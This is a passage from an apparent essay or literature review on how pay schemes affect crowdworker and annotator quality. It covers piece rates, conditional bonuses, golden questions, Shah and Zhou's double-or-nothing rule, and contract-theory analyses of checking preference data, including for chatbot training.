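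A simpler explanation may be that when the price per item doubles, so does the money a worker gives up by spending an extra minute on an item they have already finished. Unless payment depends on quality, a higher rate gives workers little financial reason to do better work. The exception is workers who expect the buyer to reject bad work, because they have more to lose at a higher rate. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) uses this to explain why higher pay raised quality in its experiments.

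Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, also found that workers respond more to the stated price than to what they really earn. The people in their experiments clearly reacted to changes in price, but not to changes in how long a task took. A buyer who lengthens the instructions without raising the price may therefore see no immediate drop in the number of people willing to do the work, even though their hourly earnings have fallen.

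Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with a quota, which pays workers only after they finish a whole bundle of items. For example, a piece rate might pay one cent for each of ten items, while a quota might pay ten cents after the tenth. Workers under the quota did better work for less pay and completed more tasks.

A quota gives people a strong reason to finish, because someone who stops after seven items earns nothing, instead of the seven cents they would earn under the piece rate. It is less clear why a quota would make people more careful, and someone who has done nine items has good reason to rush the tenth. Workers who are interrupted can also lose pay for good work under a quota, and many people in the planet experiment stopped because of phone calls, bathroom breaks or a pizza delivery. On platforms where workers already complain about unpaid time, I would want to see a quota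 tested for several weeks before relying on it.

### Piece rates for windscreens

Piece rates have worked well in some other jobs. The best-known case is Safelite, an American company that installs car windscreens. During 1994 and 1995, it gradually moved its installers from an hourly wage to a payment averaging about $20 for each piece of glass. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits also rose.

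In an earlier version of the study, Lazear (1996) estimated the total increase at 36% and found that the same installer fitted about 20% more glass after the switch. Most of the rest seems to have come from changes in who worked there, because the new scheme appealed more to fast installers. Safelite did not randomise the switch, and new managers had recently taken over. But comparing people with their own earlier output removes some possible distortions, and *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, also found a 20% gain over fixed wages.

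Installers could easily have become careless as they worked faster. Safelite had two ways of preventing this. A badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon afterwards, and the company knew who had installed it. That installer had to replace it in their own time and pay for the new glass before getting any more paid jobs. Under the second arrangement, the company gave the repair to a randomly chosen installer at the same shop, who did it without pay. Co-workers knew whose mistake it was, and pressed anyone who caused too many repairs to improve or leave.

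Safelite also guaranteed its installers about $11 an hour if their piece-rate earnings came to less, and many ended up being paid this minimum. A slow week therefore didn't leave a careful installer much worse off than before. A plain piece rate for annotation has no such minimum, so an annotator who gets a batch of difficult items has to choose between hurrying and earning less.

Evidence from other workplaces shows that piece rates can reduce quality when workers don't bear the consequences of their mistakes. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* reports a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, where a piece-rate bonus raised quantity at the expense of quality, which the bonus did not reward. In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei studied data entry, a job much closer to annotation. They followed two groups of workers, one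 monitored more closely than the other, as both moved from time rates to piece rates. Quantity rose, and with sufficient monitoring quality could improve as well.

Some annotation can meet this condition. If a labeller outlines pedestrians badly, a second person can see the mistake and send the work back. Preference comparisons seldom meet it, because there is often no correct answer to check them against. I therefore expect piece rates to damage preference data more than outlines, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

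### Who chooses which kind of pay

Safelite's change in staff suggests that a pay scheme can affect who does the work. The planet experiment could not measure this because Mao and colleagues assigned people to a scheme, whereas annotators can often choose between platforms that pay in different ways. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, offered data-entry workers a choice between a piece rate and a fixed wage, and randomised the size of the wage. People worked less productively when their pay was guaranteed, as moral hazard would predict. There was also evidence that less productive people were more inclined to take the fixed wage (adverse selection).

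A buyer who pays by the hour while competitors pay by the item may attract slower people. They may not be less accurate, since some people work slowly because they are careful. Heywood and colleagues found that "committed" workers produced more and better work, and that selecting the right people seemed to matter most when workers were paid by time. Buyers who pay by the hour may therefore need to put more effort into hiring.

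### Pay experiments with chatbots

The planet hunters could raise their accuracy only by looking harder, and workers paid by the minute took the time to do so. A worker with a chatbot can take just as long without being careful. Someone on an hourly wage can paste in an answer and wait, and an inactivity timer would not catch them if they scrolled occasionally. The temptation to use a chatbot is stronger under a piece rate, because workers can put every minute they save into another paid item.

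Few experiments since 2023 have varied pay while workers had a chatbot, and none seems to have compared pay by the item with pay by the hour. The closest is Han and Yi's *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption* (2026). In a laboratory at Peking University, 289 people, mostly students, corrected a news article, predicted which of two videos would get more views, and divided a charity's budget among four projects. About 70% of them could use a built-in chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a fixed payment for passing an easy minimum standard, a payment that rose with their score, or a tournament in which pay depended on their rank in a group of ten.

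Participants on fixed pay used the chatbot in 44.8% of tasks. Use was about 15 percentage points higher when pay rose with the score and 12 points higher in the tournament. The increase was largest for correcting the article, which chatbots do well, and was small and statistically uncertain for predicting video views. Access to the chatbot raised productivity under all three schemes, and more so when pay depended on performance. That helps an employer who wants a well-edited article, but a buyer who wants people's own judgments may get fewer of them by paying for high scores.

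This experiment is not good evidence that fixed payments keep chatbots out of paid work. Using the chatbot cost 0.25 yuan per task, so people on fixed pay had a financial reason to use it only if they thought they might otherwise miss the minimum standard. They also couldn't use the time they saved to do more tasks, which an ordinary piece rate would allow.

Paying for correct answers doesn't always lead people to use outside tools. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions with AI help, ran one pilot without a bonus for correct answers and another with one, because a bonus might lead participants to look up answers on Google or ChatGPT. Accuracy was only 3 percentage points higher with the bonus. When participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after talking to the chatbot provided, the new answer matched that chatbot's in 63 of 66 cases. This evidence is reassuring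 but indirect, since participants who already had one chatbot had little need to open another.

What the buyer rewards can also change how people use a chatbot. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Prolific, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group had a chatbot. Some people competed for a bonus for originality, while others could earn one by meeting a standard of technical quality. Among those with a chatbot, the people competing on originality kept less of its text word for word. Their writing was also more varied, clearly so for the pitches, though the difference for the stories was not statistically significant. They still used the chatbot, and their work was more alike than that of people who wrote without one. Their work also scored somewhat lower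 on technical quality.

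## Experiments on bonuses for good work

Nobody in the planet experiment earned more for being right. Ho and colleagues tested the effect of paying people more for good work in a series of randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk.

### Finding typos for a dollar

The researchers began with proofreading. They inserted 20 common spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and paid workers 50 cents to find and correct them. One group got no bonus, a second got an extra dollar if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found, and a third got the extra dollar whatever they did. Workers heard about the bonus only after accepting the task, so the offer could not affect who signed up.

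Among the experiment's 1,000 workers, those with the 75% target found 1.3 more typos on average than those without a bonus. The unconditional dollar also added 1.3. But the conditional bonus was much cheaper, because slightly under half of the workers offered it earned it. The average payment was $0.97 with the conditional bonus and $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. Each extra typo cost the buyer about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional dollar.

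Ho and colleagues then varied the target. Asking workers to find 25% of the typos that others found helped about as much as asking for 75%, although the evidence for the lower target was weaker. Asking for 100% brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. A target of at least 5 typos was practically the same as 25%, since each article contained 20, yet workers with this target found 1.9 fewer typos than those with the percentage. They did not stop reading any earlier. Workers with the percentage target may have found more because they did not know how many typos there were and thought they needed more than 5.

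*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, concludes that bonuses work better when the evaluation criteria are clear. In the proofreading task, however, people did better work when the target was vaguer. Vague targets could still do harm in commercial annotation, where workers already complain that they cannot tell how platforms judge them.

The size of the bonus also mattered. With the target back at 75%, a 5-cent bonus did little. Larger bonuses helped, but each further increase added less. Very small bonuses may even do harm. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ questions when they earned a tiny bonus for correct answers than when they earned no bonus.

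Bonuses seem to have worked no better when they were a surprise. To test whether workers tried harder out of gratitude for an unexpected bonus, the researchers asked people to decide whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. A surprise dollar on top of a 50-cent payment had about the same effect as advertising $1.50 from the start. Both groups did better than workers who got only 50 cents, and workers who could earn the dollar by getting 80% of the pairs right did best.

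### Tasks where bonuses failed

Bonuses did not help in every task. In one, 220 workers transcribed two handwritten pages, and some could earn a $1 bonus by getting 90% of the words right on one of the pages. Workers without a bonus already averaged 95.2%, so there was little room to improve. On the harder page, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

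In another task, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers without a bonus got 75.4% of the words right, which left room for improvement. The researchers tried $1 bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% and 90%, and none made a significant difference. Most people probably could not make out the difficult words, however hard they tried.

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only when a task is effort-responsive, meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. They used time spent on the task as a rough measure of effort. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. In the two transcription tasks, people who took longer did no better.

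*Bias in the Loop* (2025) fits this pattern. Annotators checked AI suggestions that contained deliberate errors, some of which could be spotted only with knowledge of how companies report greenhouse gas emissions. A bonus had no significant effect on any of four measures of performance. Correct and incorrect annotations took the same average time, 55 seconds. Accuracy was only 31% when spotting an error required a conceptual understanding of the rules. However, only the top 10% of annotators could earn the bonus, so many may have thought it was out of reach.

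Ho and colleagues recommend running a cheap pilot before paying bonuses. The buyer gives the task to a few workers for a fixed payment and plots the quality of each person's work against the time they took. A bonus may be worth trying if slower workers do clearly better; otherwise, the buyer can save the money.

The pilot can mislead because it compares different people. If the slowest workers are also the most skilled, time and quality will rise together even if nobody could improve by slowing down. Chatbots can hide a real effect, since someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may be both fast and accurate. A safer test is to offer the bonus to a random half of the pilot group. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying people in studies of AI-assisted decisions, also suggests piloting different bonus schemes.

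### Fear of rejection

Ho and colleagues attribute the effect of the unconditional dollar to workers' fear of rejection, which makes even ordinary pay work a little like a bonus for quality. To test this, they told half of the proofreaders that they would be paid if they found at least one typo. This was practically a guarantee, since the first typo always came before the third line. Workers with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when both groups got the unconditional dollar. The guarantee made no significant difference to workers with the 75% target. A buyer who wants to spare workers the fear of not being paid could therefore guarantee the base payment and use a bonus to keep quality up.

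The researchers express the worker's choice as a formula:

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here q is the quality of the work, p is the base payment and b is the bonus. Pr(base | q) is the worker's estimate of the chance of getting the base payment for work of that quality, and Pr(bonus | q) is the same for the bonus. The last term, c(q), represents the time and effort the work takes. The worker chooses the quality that maximizes U, the expected benefit after subtracting c(q). The standard economic model leaves out the worker's doubts about the base payment.

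As a made-up example, suppose a worker would want at least 20 cents extra to proofread carefully. The worker thinks the buyer would accept careful work 95% of the time and hasty work 75% of the time.

- With a base payment of 50 cents, care is worth an extra 10 cents (20% of 50), so the worker hurries.
- With a base payment of $1.50, care is worth 30 cents, so the worker takes care.
- If the buyer guarantees the payment, care is worth nothing at any rate of pay.
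- Suppose the buyer pays 50 cents plus a $1 bonus, and care raises the chance of earning the bonus from 20% to 60%. Care is then worth 50 cents.
- If the bonus is only 5 cents, care is worth 12 cents and the worker hurries again.

A target that is too easy or too hard also fails, because care then hardly changes the chance of earning the bonus.

The formula can explain why studies disagree about whether higher pay improves quality. A higher base payment helps only if workers think that better work is more likely to be accepted. Mason and Watts, who found no improvement, had given their workers extra instructions, which may have made clear how much work was enough to be accepted. In other studies, the task was so easy that people did well even for low pay.

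Studies of bonuses disagree partly because they tested different amounts. Shaw, Horton and Chen offered 3 cents on top of base pay of 30 cents and saw little effect. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) offered between 4 and 32 cents on top of 1 cent. Quality was about the same at every bonus level, possibly because even 4 cents was enough to get people's full effort. Everyone in that study was offered a bonus, so it cannot show whether bonuses helped.

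These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. Ho and colleagues inferred what workers believed from how well they worked, and the formula can fit almost any outcome if one assumes the right beliefs. The guarantee experiment is the best evidence for the formula because the researchers deliberately changed what workers had reason to believe.

### Matching an expert, and changing the bonus

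Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier success for bonuses. Harris (2011) had Mechanical Turk workers judge 48 résumés against job descriptions, and paid some of them a bonus whenever they agreed with an experienced recruiter. When workers marked each résumé as relevant or not, those without a bonus picked out 33% of the résumés the recruiter considered relevant, while those with a bonus picked out 67% and took longer. Judging résumés is closer to producing preference data than finding typos is, because the "correct" answer was one person's opinion.

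The 2013 study by Yin and colleagues also found that people respond to changes in a bonus. Each worker did two tasks in a row, such as finding five differences between two pictures. Some were offered a 32-cent bonus for the first pair of pictures and 4 cents for the second, while others were offered 4 cents for both. From the first pair to the second, the number of differences found by workers whose bonus was cut fell by 0.62 relative to workers offered 4 cents throughout. Raising the bonus between tasks tended to improve the work. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, as Mason and Watts did for their own results. If so, a platform that cuts its bonus halfway through a project may get worse work than one that never offered more.

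A bonus on some items can also affect work on the rest. *Monetary Interventions in Crowdsourcing Task Switching* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2014) describes an experiment in which 1,268 workers saw the names of colours printed in various colours and had to type the first letter of either the word or the print colour. On a few of the 96 items, they could earn 2 cents for a correct answer within one second. They sped up on the other items too, and their accuracy on those fell by 0.7 or 2 percentage points, depending on where the researchers placed the bonuses. The workers may have concluded that the buyer cared about speed everywhere. An annotator offered a bonus for detailed explanations on some items might likewise start padding the explanations on every item.

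Even a bonus that improves quality may cost the buyer more than it brings in, because the buyer also pays it for answers that would have been good anyway. Suppose a good answer is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and a 5-cent bonus raises the share of good answers from 50% to 60%. On average, the buyer gains 1.5 cents per item and pays 3 cents in bonuses. Yin and Chen (2015), in *Bonus or Not?*, found a similar problem with real workers doing word puzzles. With a good answer again valued at 15 cents, the buyer did better by paying no bonus than by offering one on every puzzle or on half of them.

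Yin and Chen then used a statistical model to decide, from each worker's earlier answers, when a bonus was likely to help. The best version left the buyer 27% better off than paying no bonus. Two other versions gained 3% and 13%, which could easily be chance. With only 50 workers per scheme, the 27% gain is also uncertain. A buyer who valued good answers more highly might still do best by offering a bonus on every task.

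### Double or nothing

Most of these bonuses encourage guessing. Someone who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing, and the buyer cannot tell a guess from knowledge. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a bonus that gives people a reason to admit when they don't know.

Workers can answer each item or mark it "I'm not sure". The bonus depends only on the golden questions and starts at a small amount. Each correct answer multiplies it by a fixed factor, each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

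If the buyer wants people to answer only when their confidence is above some threshold T, the factor is 1/T. With a threshold of 50%, each correct answer doubles the bonus, so with three golden questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents.

Suppose the bonus has reached 20 cents and the worker is 70% sure of the next answer. Skipping keeps the 20 cents. Answering gives a 70% chance of 40 cents, which is worth 28 cents on average, so answering is better. If the worker is only 40% sure, answering is worth 16 cents on average, so skipping is better. The worker doesn't know the running total or which items are golden, but the better choice is the same for any total above zero.

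On a yes/no item, the threshold has to be above 50%, because even someone with no idea can be 50% sure. When Shah and Zhou asked people whether a photograph showed the Golden Gate Bridge, each correct answer to a golden question raised the bonus by 50%, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

A simpler rule also rewards honest skipping. The buyer can divide the maximum equally among the golden questions and pay a full share for a correct answer, T times that share for a skipped question and nothing for a wrong answer. The table compares the two rules for three golden questions, a threshold of 50% and a maximum of 80 cents.

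| Golden answers | Double or nothing | Adding up shares |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents | 67 cents |
| Two correct, one wrong | 0 | 53 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Random clicking on yes/no items (average) | 10 cents | 40 cents |

Adding up shares penalizes honest mistakes less than double or nothing does, but pays four times as much for random clicking. The gap grows quickly with more golden questions. With ten, random clicking would earn less than a tenth of a cent on average under double or nothing, but 40 cents if shares are added up.

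Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also meets a condition they call "no free lunch", which requires that a worker get the minimum payment if all their attempted answers to golden questions are wrong. Their rule wipes out the bonus after one mistake, even though "no free lunch" requires this only when every attempted answer is wrong.

The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. Answering and skipping must be worth the same to this person, or the threshold would be somewhere else. With all the other answers held fixed, this means:

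T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose there are two golden questions, the minimum payment is zero, and the worker gets the first one wrong. If the worker skips the second, every attempted answer is wrong, so the payment on the right-hand side of the equation is zero. Payments cannot be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero, and the worker gets nothing even if the second answer is right. Once a wrong answer always pays nothing, the equation becomes the multiplication rule, pay if right = pay if skipped ÷ T.

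The rule is harsh on careful people who make occasional mistakes. Someone who answers every question and is right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of keeping the bonus with three golden questions, but only 35% with ten. Shah and Zhou assume that workers care only about their average pay. They think this assumption is reasonable for people who do dozens of small tasks a day. It is less reasonable for someone who depends on one large project.

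Another version reduces the penalty by letting workers mark their answers "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure". In the bridge task, a moderately sure answer raised the bonus by 40% if it was right and halved it if it was wrong. Only a wrong answer marked "absolutely sure" cut the bonus to zero.

Shah and Zhou tested both versions, skipping and stating confidence, in nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, including recognising dog breeds and flags, reading licence plates and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used each version, and another 35 had to answer every question and earned a fixed sum for each golden question they got right. Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted, usually for the same total cost or less.

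Skipping leaves the buyer with fewer answers, so the researchers also combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the version with skipping still had fewer errors, often less than half as many.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule, because workers on ordinary pay had no "I'm not sure" button. The button alone might have prevented many of the errors. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that people can fully understand a payment rule after a few minutes of work for a few cents. They expect the rule to matter more when workers use it for longer and start looking for ways around it.

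### Preference comparisons and expert writing

All nine of these tasks had a definite right answer, and Shah and Zhou's proof assumes one. When an annotator compares two chatbot answers, "I'm not sure" could come to mean "I doubt the buyer agrees with me." Suppose someone strongly prefers the shorter answer but suspects that the buyer's golden questions favour the longer one. Double or nothing gives them a reason to skip the item or choose the longer answer. The buyer would get fewer dissenting opinions, and people would look more unanimous in the data than they are.

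Ordinary bonuses have a milder form of this problem. Harris's workers got better at predicting what a recruiter would choose. This helps a buyer who wants the recruiter's judgment, as OpenAI wanted its own researchers' judgment for InstructGPT, but not one who wants to know what the public prefers.

Preference data may contain items on which nearly everyone should agree, such as a choice between a safe answer and a plainly dangerous one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) used such items as golden questions for 90 annotators on Prolific, who earned a bonus of half their base payment if they got every one right. The researchers kept only items for which the answer people had preferred earlier was a reliable guide to quality. Performance on these items can help identify annotators who aren't reading. But an annotator who recognises the obvious items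 could take care with those and rush through the close calls, where human judgment is most useful.

Liu and colleagues check whether annotators make the same choice when they see the same comparison again, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A bonus for consistency allows for unusual tastes, but annotators could also earn it with almost no effort by always picking the longer answer.

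Expert writing would probably improve somewhat with more effort. A biologist can check references, test a calculation or rewrite a confusing paragraph, and a bonus might pay for that time. But it cannot supply knowledge the biologist lacks, just as it could not help people understand an unfamiliar accent. Judging a $200 answer is also expensive, because it may require another expert. Nor is it clear how large the bonus would have to be. The $1 bonus that worked in proofreading was twice the base payment, and the same ratio would mean a $400 bonus on a $200 answer. A much smaller percentage might be enough, since a 10% bonus would be $20 for the biologist and only 5 cents for the proofreader, and $20 is more noticeable. However, none of these experiments tested bonuses on work at that price.

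## Contract theory: how many checks and how large a bonus

The researchers in these experiments chose their bonuses largely by trial and error. Contract theory is an attempt to calculate the right amount in advance, assuming that annotators care only about money and effort. The planet hunters were more conscientious than that, but the assumption is reasonable for the people most likely to submit junk.

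### The smallest bonus that works

Suppose the base payment is guaranteed, the bonus depends on passing a test, and the annotator either works carefully or clicks at random. The formula that Ho and colleagues used then reduces to a single condition. Care pays off if:

bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing without it) ≥ cost of care

In the earlier $0.20 example, careful work on a yes/no item took 60 seconds and clicking took 5. Working carefully adds 55 seconds an item, or about 92 minutes for a batch of 100. If the annotator's time is worth $12 an hour, that extra time costs $18.33. We assume careful answers are right 90% of the time and guesses 50%.

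The buyer hides ten golden questions in the batch and pays the bonus for at least eight correct answers. A careful annotator passes 93% of the time and a guesser 5.5%. The bonus has to be at least $18.33 divided by the difference between these rates, 0.875, which is about $21. If the buyer hides only three golden questions and requires three correct answers, the pass rates are 73% and 12.5%, and the bonus has to be about $30.

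The whole batch paid only $20 under the piece rate. If the buyer wants careful annotators to earn $20 on average, a $21 bonus leaves 52 cents for the base payment. Almost all the pay then depends on the test, and the 7% of careful annotators who fail it earn 52 cents for 100 minutes of work. With three golden questions, 27% of careful annotators fail, and the buyer can't keep their average pay down to $20 because a careful annotator expects about $22 from the bonus alone.

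Adding more golden questions improves fairness more than it reduces the bonus. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, only about 1% of careful annotators fail, but the bonus is still about $19. It can't go below $18.33, because even with a perfect test it has to compensate annotators for the effort of being careful. The 20 golden questions would also take up a fifth of the batch without producing new data, since the buyer already knows their answers.

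In the experiments, much smaller bonuses sometimes worked, partly because people also feared rejection.

### Choosing the golden questions

The calculation assumes that annotators can't recognise the golden questions. If they can, they could answer those ten carefully, click through the other 90, and still have a 93% chance of the bonus. This would cut their cost from $18.33 to $1.83.

It also assumes that careful people agree on the answers. If careful annotators choose the answer the buyer counts as correct only 60% of the time, they would pass the ten-question test 17% of the time, and the bonus would have to rise to about $163.

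*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* also concludes that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items. To find such questions in preference data, the researchers used a reward model and picked the pairs where it was most confident about which answer people would prefer. In most of the six datasets they tested, among the 10% of pairs where the model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. They suggest having experts filter the candidates, and recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because a small set is easier for annotators to beat.

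Their Prolific experiment compared such questions with the attention checks common in surveys. Each annotator saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer answer in each. Their choices on two of the pairs determined the bonus. Half of the annotators saw these two pairs in the same format as the rest, while the other half saw them with an added instruction to select a particular response. The researchers compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

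| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Visible instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better. With 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The seven remaining pairs also had fairly clear answers, so we learn little about pairs that are harder to judge.

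### When a chatbot can pass the test

The bonus condition depends on how much more often a careful person passes the test than someone taking the easiest shortcut. Random clicking is a poor shortcut, but suppose the annotator can instead paste in a chatbot's answers, still at 5 seconds an item. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time passes the ten-question test 82% of the time, compared with 93% for a careful person, and the bonus needed rises from $21 to about $167. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, it passes as often as a careful person, so no bonus can motivate care, and if it is more accurate than that, a bonus gives people another reason to paste.

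Chatbots have already reached this point on some preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, reports that chatbots were more efficient and more reliable than human annotators at comparing answers to maths and coding problems. Using a reward model to choose golden questions may make the problem worse, because it selects the pairs that a model finds easiest, and a chatbot would probably pass a test made of them.

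Buyers often give annotators an AI assistant, so that people only have to check its suggestions. Yin, Su and Li (2026) analysed this arrangement in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the assistant is wrong with probability p, and a person who checks its suggestion catches an error with probability q. The final answer is wrong only if the assistant errs and the person misses it, so checking raises accuracy by p × q.

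If checking an item costs the annotator 18.33 cents and catches every error, a buyer who pays for correct answers has to offer at least 18.33 cents ÷ p for each one to make checking worthwhile, where p is the assistant's error rate. That is $1.83 when the assistant errs on 10% of items and $18.33 when it errs on 1%. The annotator collects this payment on nearly every item, because nearly every answer is correct even without checking.

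A better payment scale helps but doesn't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for golden questions, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. For annotators who care only about their average pay, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p if the rule is linear, and at least in proportion to log(1/p) if it is nonlinear. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%.

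Their solution is to plant errors. On a random share of items, the buyer makes the assistant suggest an answer known to be wrong, and pays a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If one item in ten has a planted error, a bonus of $1.83 per correction covers the cost of checking all ten, no matter how rarely the assistant makes mistakes on its own. To plant an error, the buyer can alter a good suggestion or reuse a real mistake that someone corrected earlier. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as planted, but the buyer has to collect enough of them first.

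This works best when the buyer controls the assistant. An annotator who secretly consults another chatbot will see that chatbot's answer and may spot the planted error without effort. The buyer could use items that most chatbots get wrong, but Yin and colleagues note that this would distort the mix of data. Golden questions also become harder to find, because they now need an answer that careful people agree on and chatbots miss, and such items become scarcer as chatbots improve. The researchers tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated annotators, so they couldn't see whether real people would learn to spot the planted errors.

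Keeping a person in the process may not be worth the money. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same paradox. In their analysis, an organisation may reasonably rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. A buyer who wants correct answers to maths problems can rely on the AI alone, but a buyer who wants to know what people prefer can't, because a chatbot's choice is only a guess at what people would choose.

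### Checking people's preferences

For many preference comparisons, the buyer has no correct answer to use as a golden question. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to check the work in this case. Both estimate η, the share of items on which the annotator pays attention instead of choosing at random.

One method has an expert judge some of the same items as the annotator and counts how often they agree. The chance of agreement is (1 + cη)/2, where η is the share of items the annotator judges attentively and c measures how strongly the annotator and the expert lean the same way. If careful annotators and experts each have an 80% chance of preferring answer A, c is 0.36. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who is attentive on 80% of the items agrees 64.4% of the time. To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the expert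 would have to judge roughly 1,900 items.

The 80% in this example is invented, but Liu and colleagues find a similar problem in real preference data. For three of the four datasets they examined, even the best possible test needed between 100 and 500 items per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, the company would have to check a few hundred of them every week. A company that can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check their work.

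The other method, the self-consistency check, repeats some items. The chance that an annotator's two answers match is (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ/2 is the share of repeats on which an attentive person gives two different answers. With δ at 0.02, a value Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, a fully attentive annotator's answers match 99% of the time and the 80% attentive annotator's match 89% of the time. About 60 repeated items are enough to tell the two annotators apart.

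This advantage shrinks if attentive people often change their minds. If they contradict themselves on a fifth of the repeats, the buyer needs about 530 repeated items. That rate may be realistic for some questions, since Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people make up many of these opinions on the spot. The method also relies on careless annotators answering at random each time, but someone who pastes from a chatbot may be nearly as consistent as an attentive person.

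Expert checks, like checks against the majority, penalise honest people with unusual tastes. If an annotator's taste is the opposite of the expert's, c is negative, so a bigger bonus makes coin-flipping more attractive.

### Two-level and linear pay

The bonus condition so far compares full care with none, but an annotator can also take care on most items and guess on a few. With ten golden questions and a $21 bonus, the most profitable plan is to guess on about 6 of the 100 items. This saves $1.10 worth of time and lowers the chance of passing from 93% to 88%, which reduces the expected bonus by about 99 cents. To make full care the most profitable plan, the buyer would have to raise the bonus to about $27.

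Adding golden questions doesn't stop this. An annotator who takes care on 75% of the items gets 80% of the answers right on average, which is the pass mark. With more golden questions, luck matters less, so the annotator can safely go closer to 75%. If the buyer raises the pass mark, the annotator will again aim just above it.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* shows that when annotators respond to the test by keeping their accuracy close to the pass mark, their chance of failing shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts the failure rate to about a fourteenth. If annotators had a fixed accuracy above the pass mark, the failure rate would shrink exponentially as the buyer added questions.

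Linear pay has no pass mark and rises by a fixed amount with each correct answer. In the 100-item example, care raises the average score on a ten-question test from five to nine, so each correct answer must be worth $18.33 ÷ 4, or $4.58. The table compares this with two-level pay, which has only a base payment and a bonus. A fully careful annotator averages $20 under both.

| Golden questions correct | Two-level pay | Linear pay |
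|---|---|---|
| 10 | $21.47 | $24.58 |
| 9 | $21.47 | $20.00 |
| 8 | $21.47 | $15.42 |
| 7 | $0.52 | $10.83 |
| 5 | $0.52 | $1.67 |
| 3 | $0.52 | −$7.50 |

A careful annotator who has bad luck and scores seven loses much less under linear pay. But anyone who scores four or below owes the buyer money, and a guesser would score that low 38% of the time. The buyer probably can't collect unless it holds a deposit or delays some of the pay. If it pays these low scorers nothing instead of charging them, guessing becomes more attractive and each correct answer has to be worth more than $4.58.

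Liu and colleagues measure both schemes against an ideal contract, in which the buyer can see exactly how attentive the annotator is. Real contracts fall short of it because annotators dislike risk, and the buyer has to pay them extra to accept the chance of losing money through bad luck. The shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows:

- Under two-level pay, it is Θ(1/√(I n log n)).
- Under linear pay, it is Θ(1/(I n)).

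The symbol Θ means "in proportion to, for large n, ignoring constant factors". Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the shortfall to a hundredth under linear pay but only to about a fourteenth under two-level pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract improves faster than linear pay.

The Fisher information I measures how much each check reveals about attention. For an expert check, I = c²/(1 − c²η²), where η is the level of attention the buyer wants. For a repeated item, 1 − δ replaces c. With the numbers above and η = 0.9, a repeated item carries about 30 times as much information as an expert check, so under linear pay the buyer would need about 30 times as many expert checks as repeated items to get equally close to the ideal.

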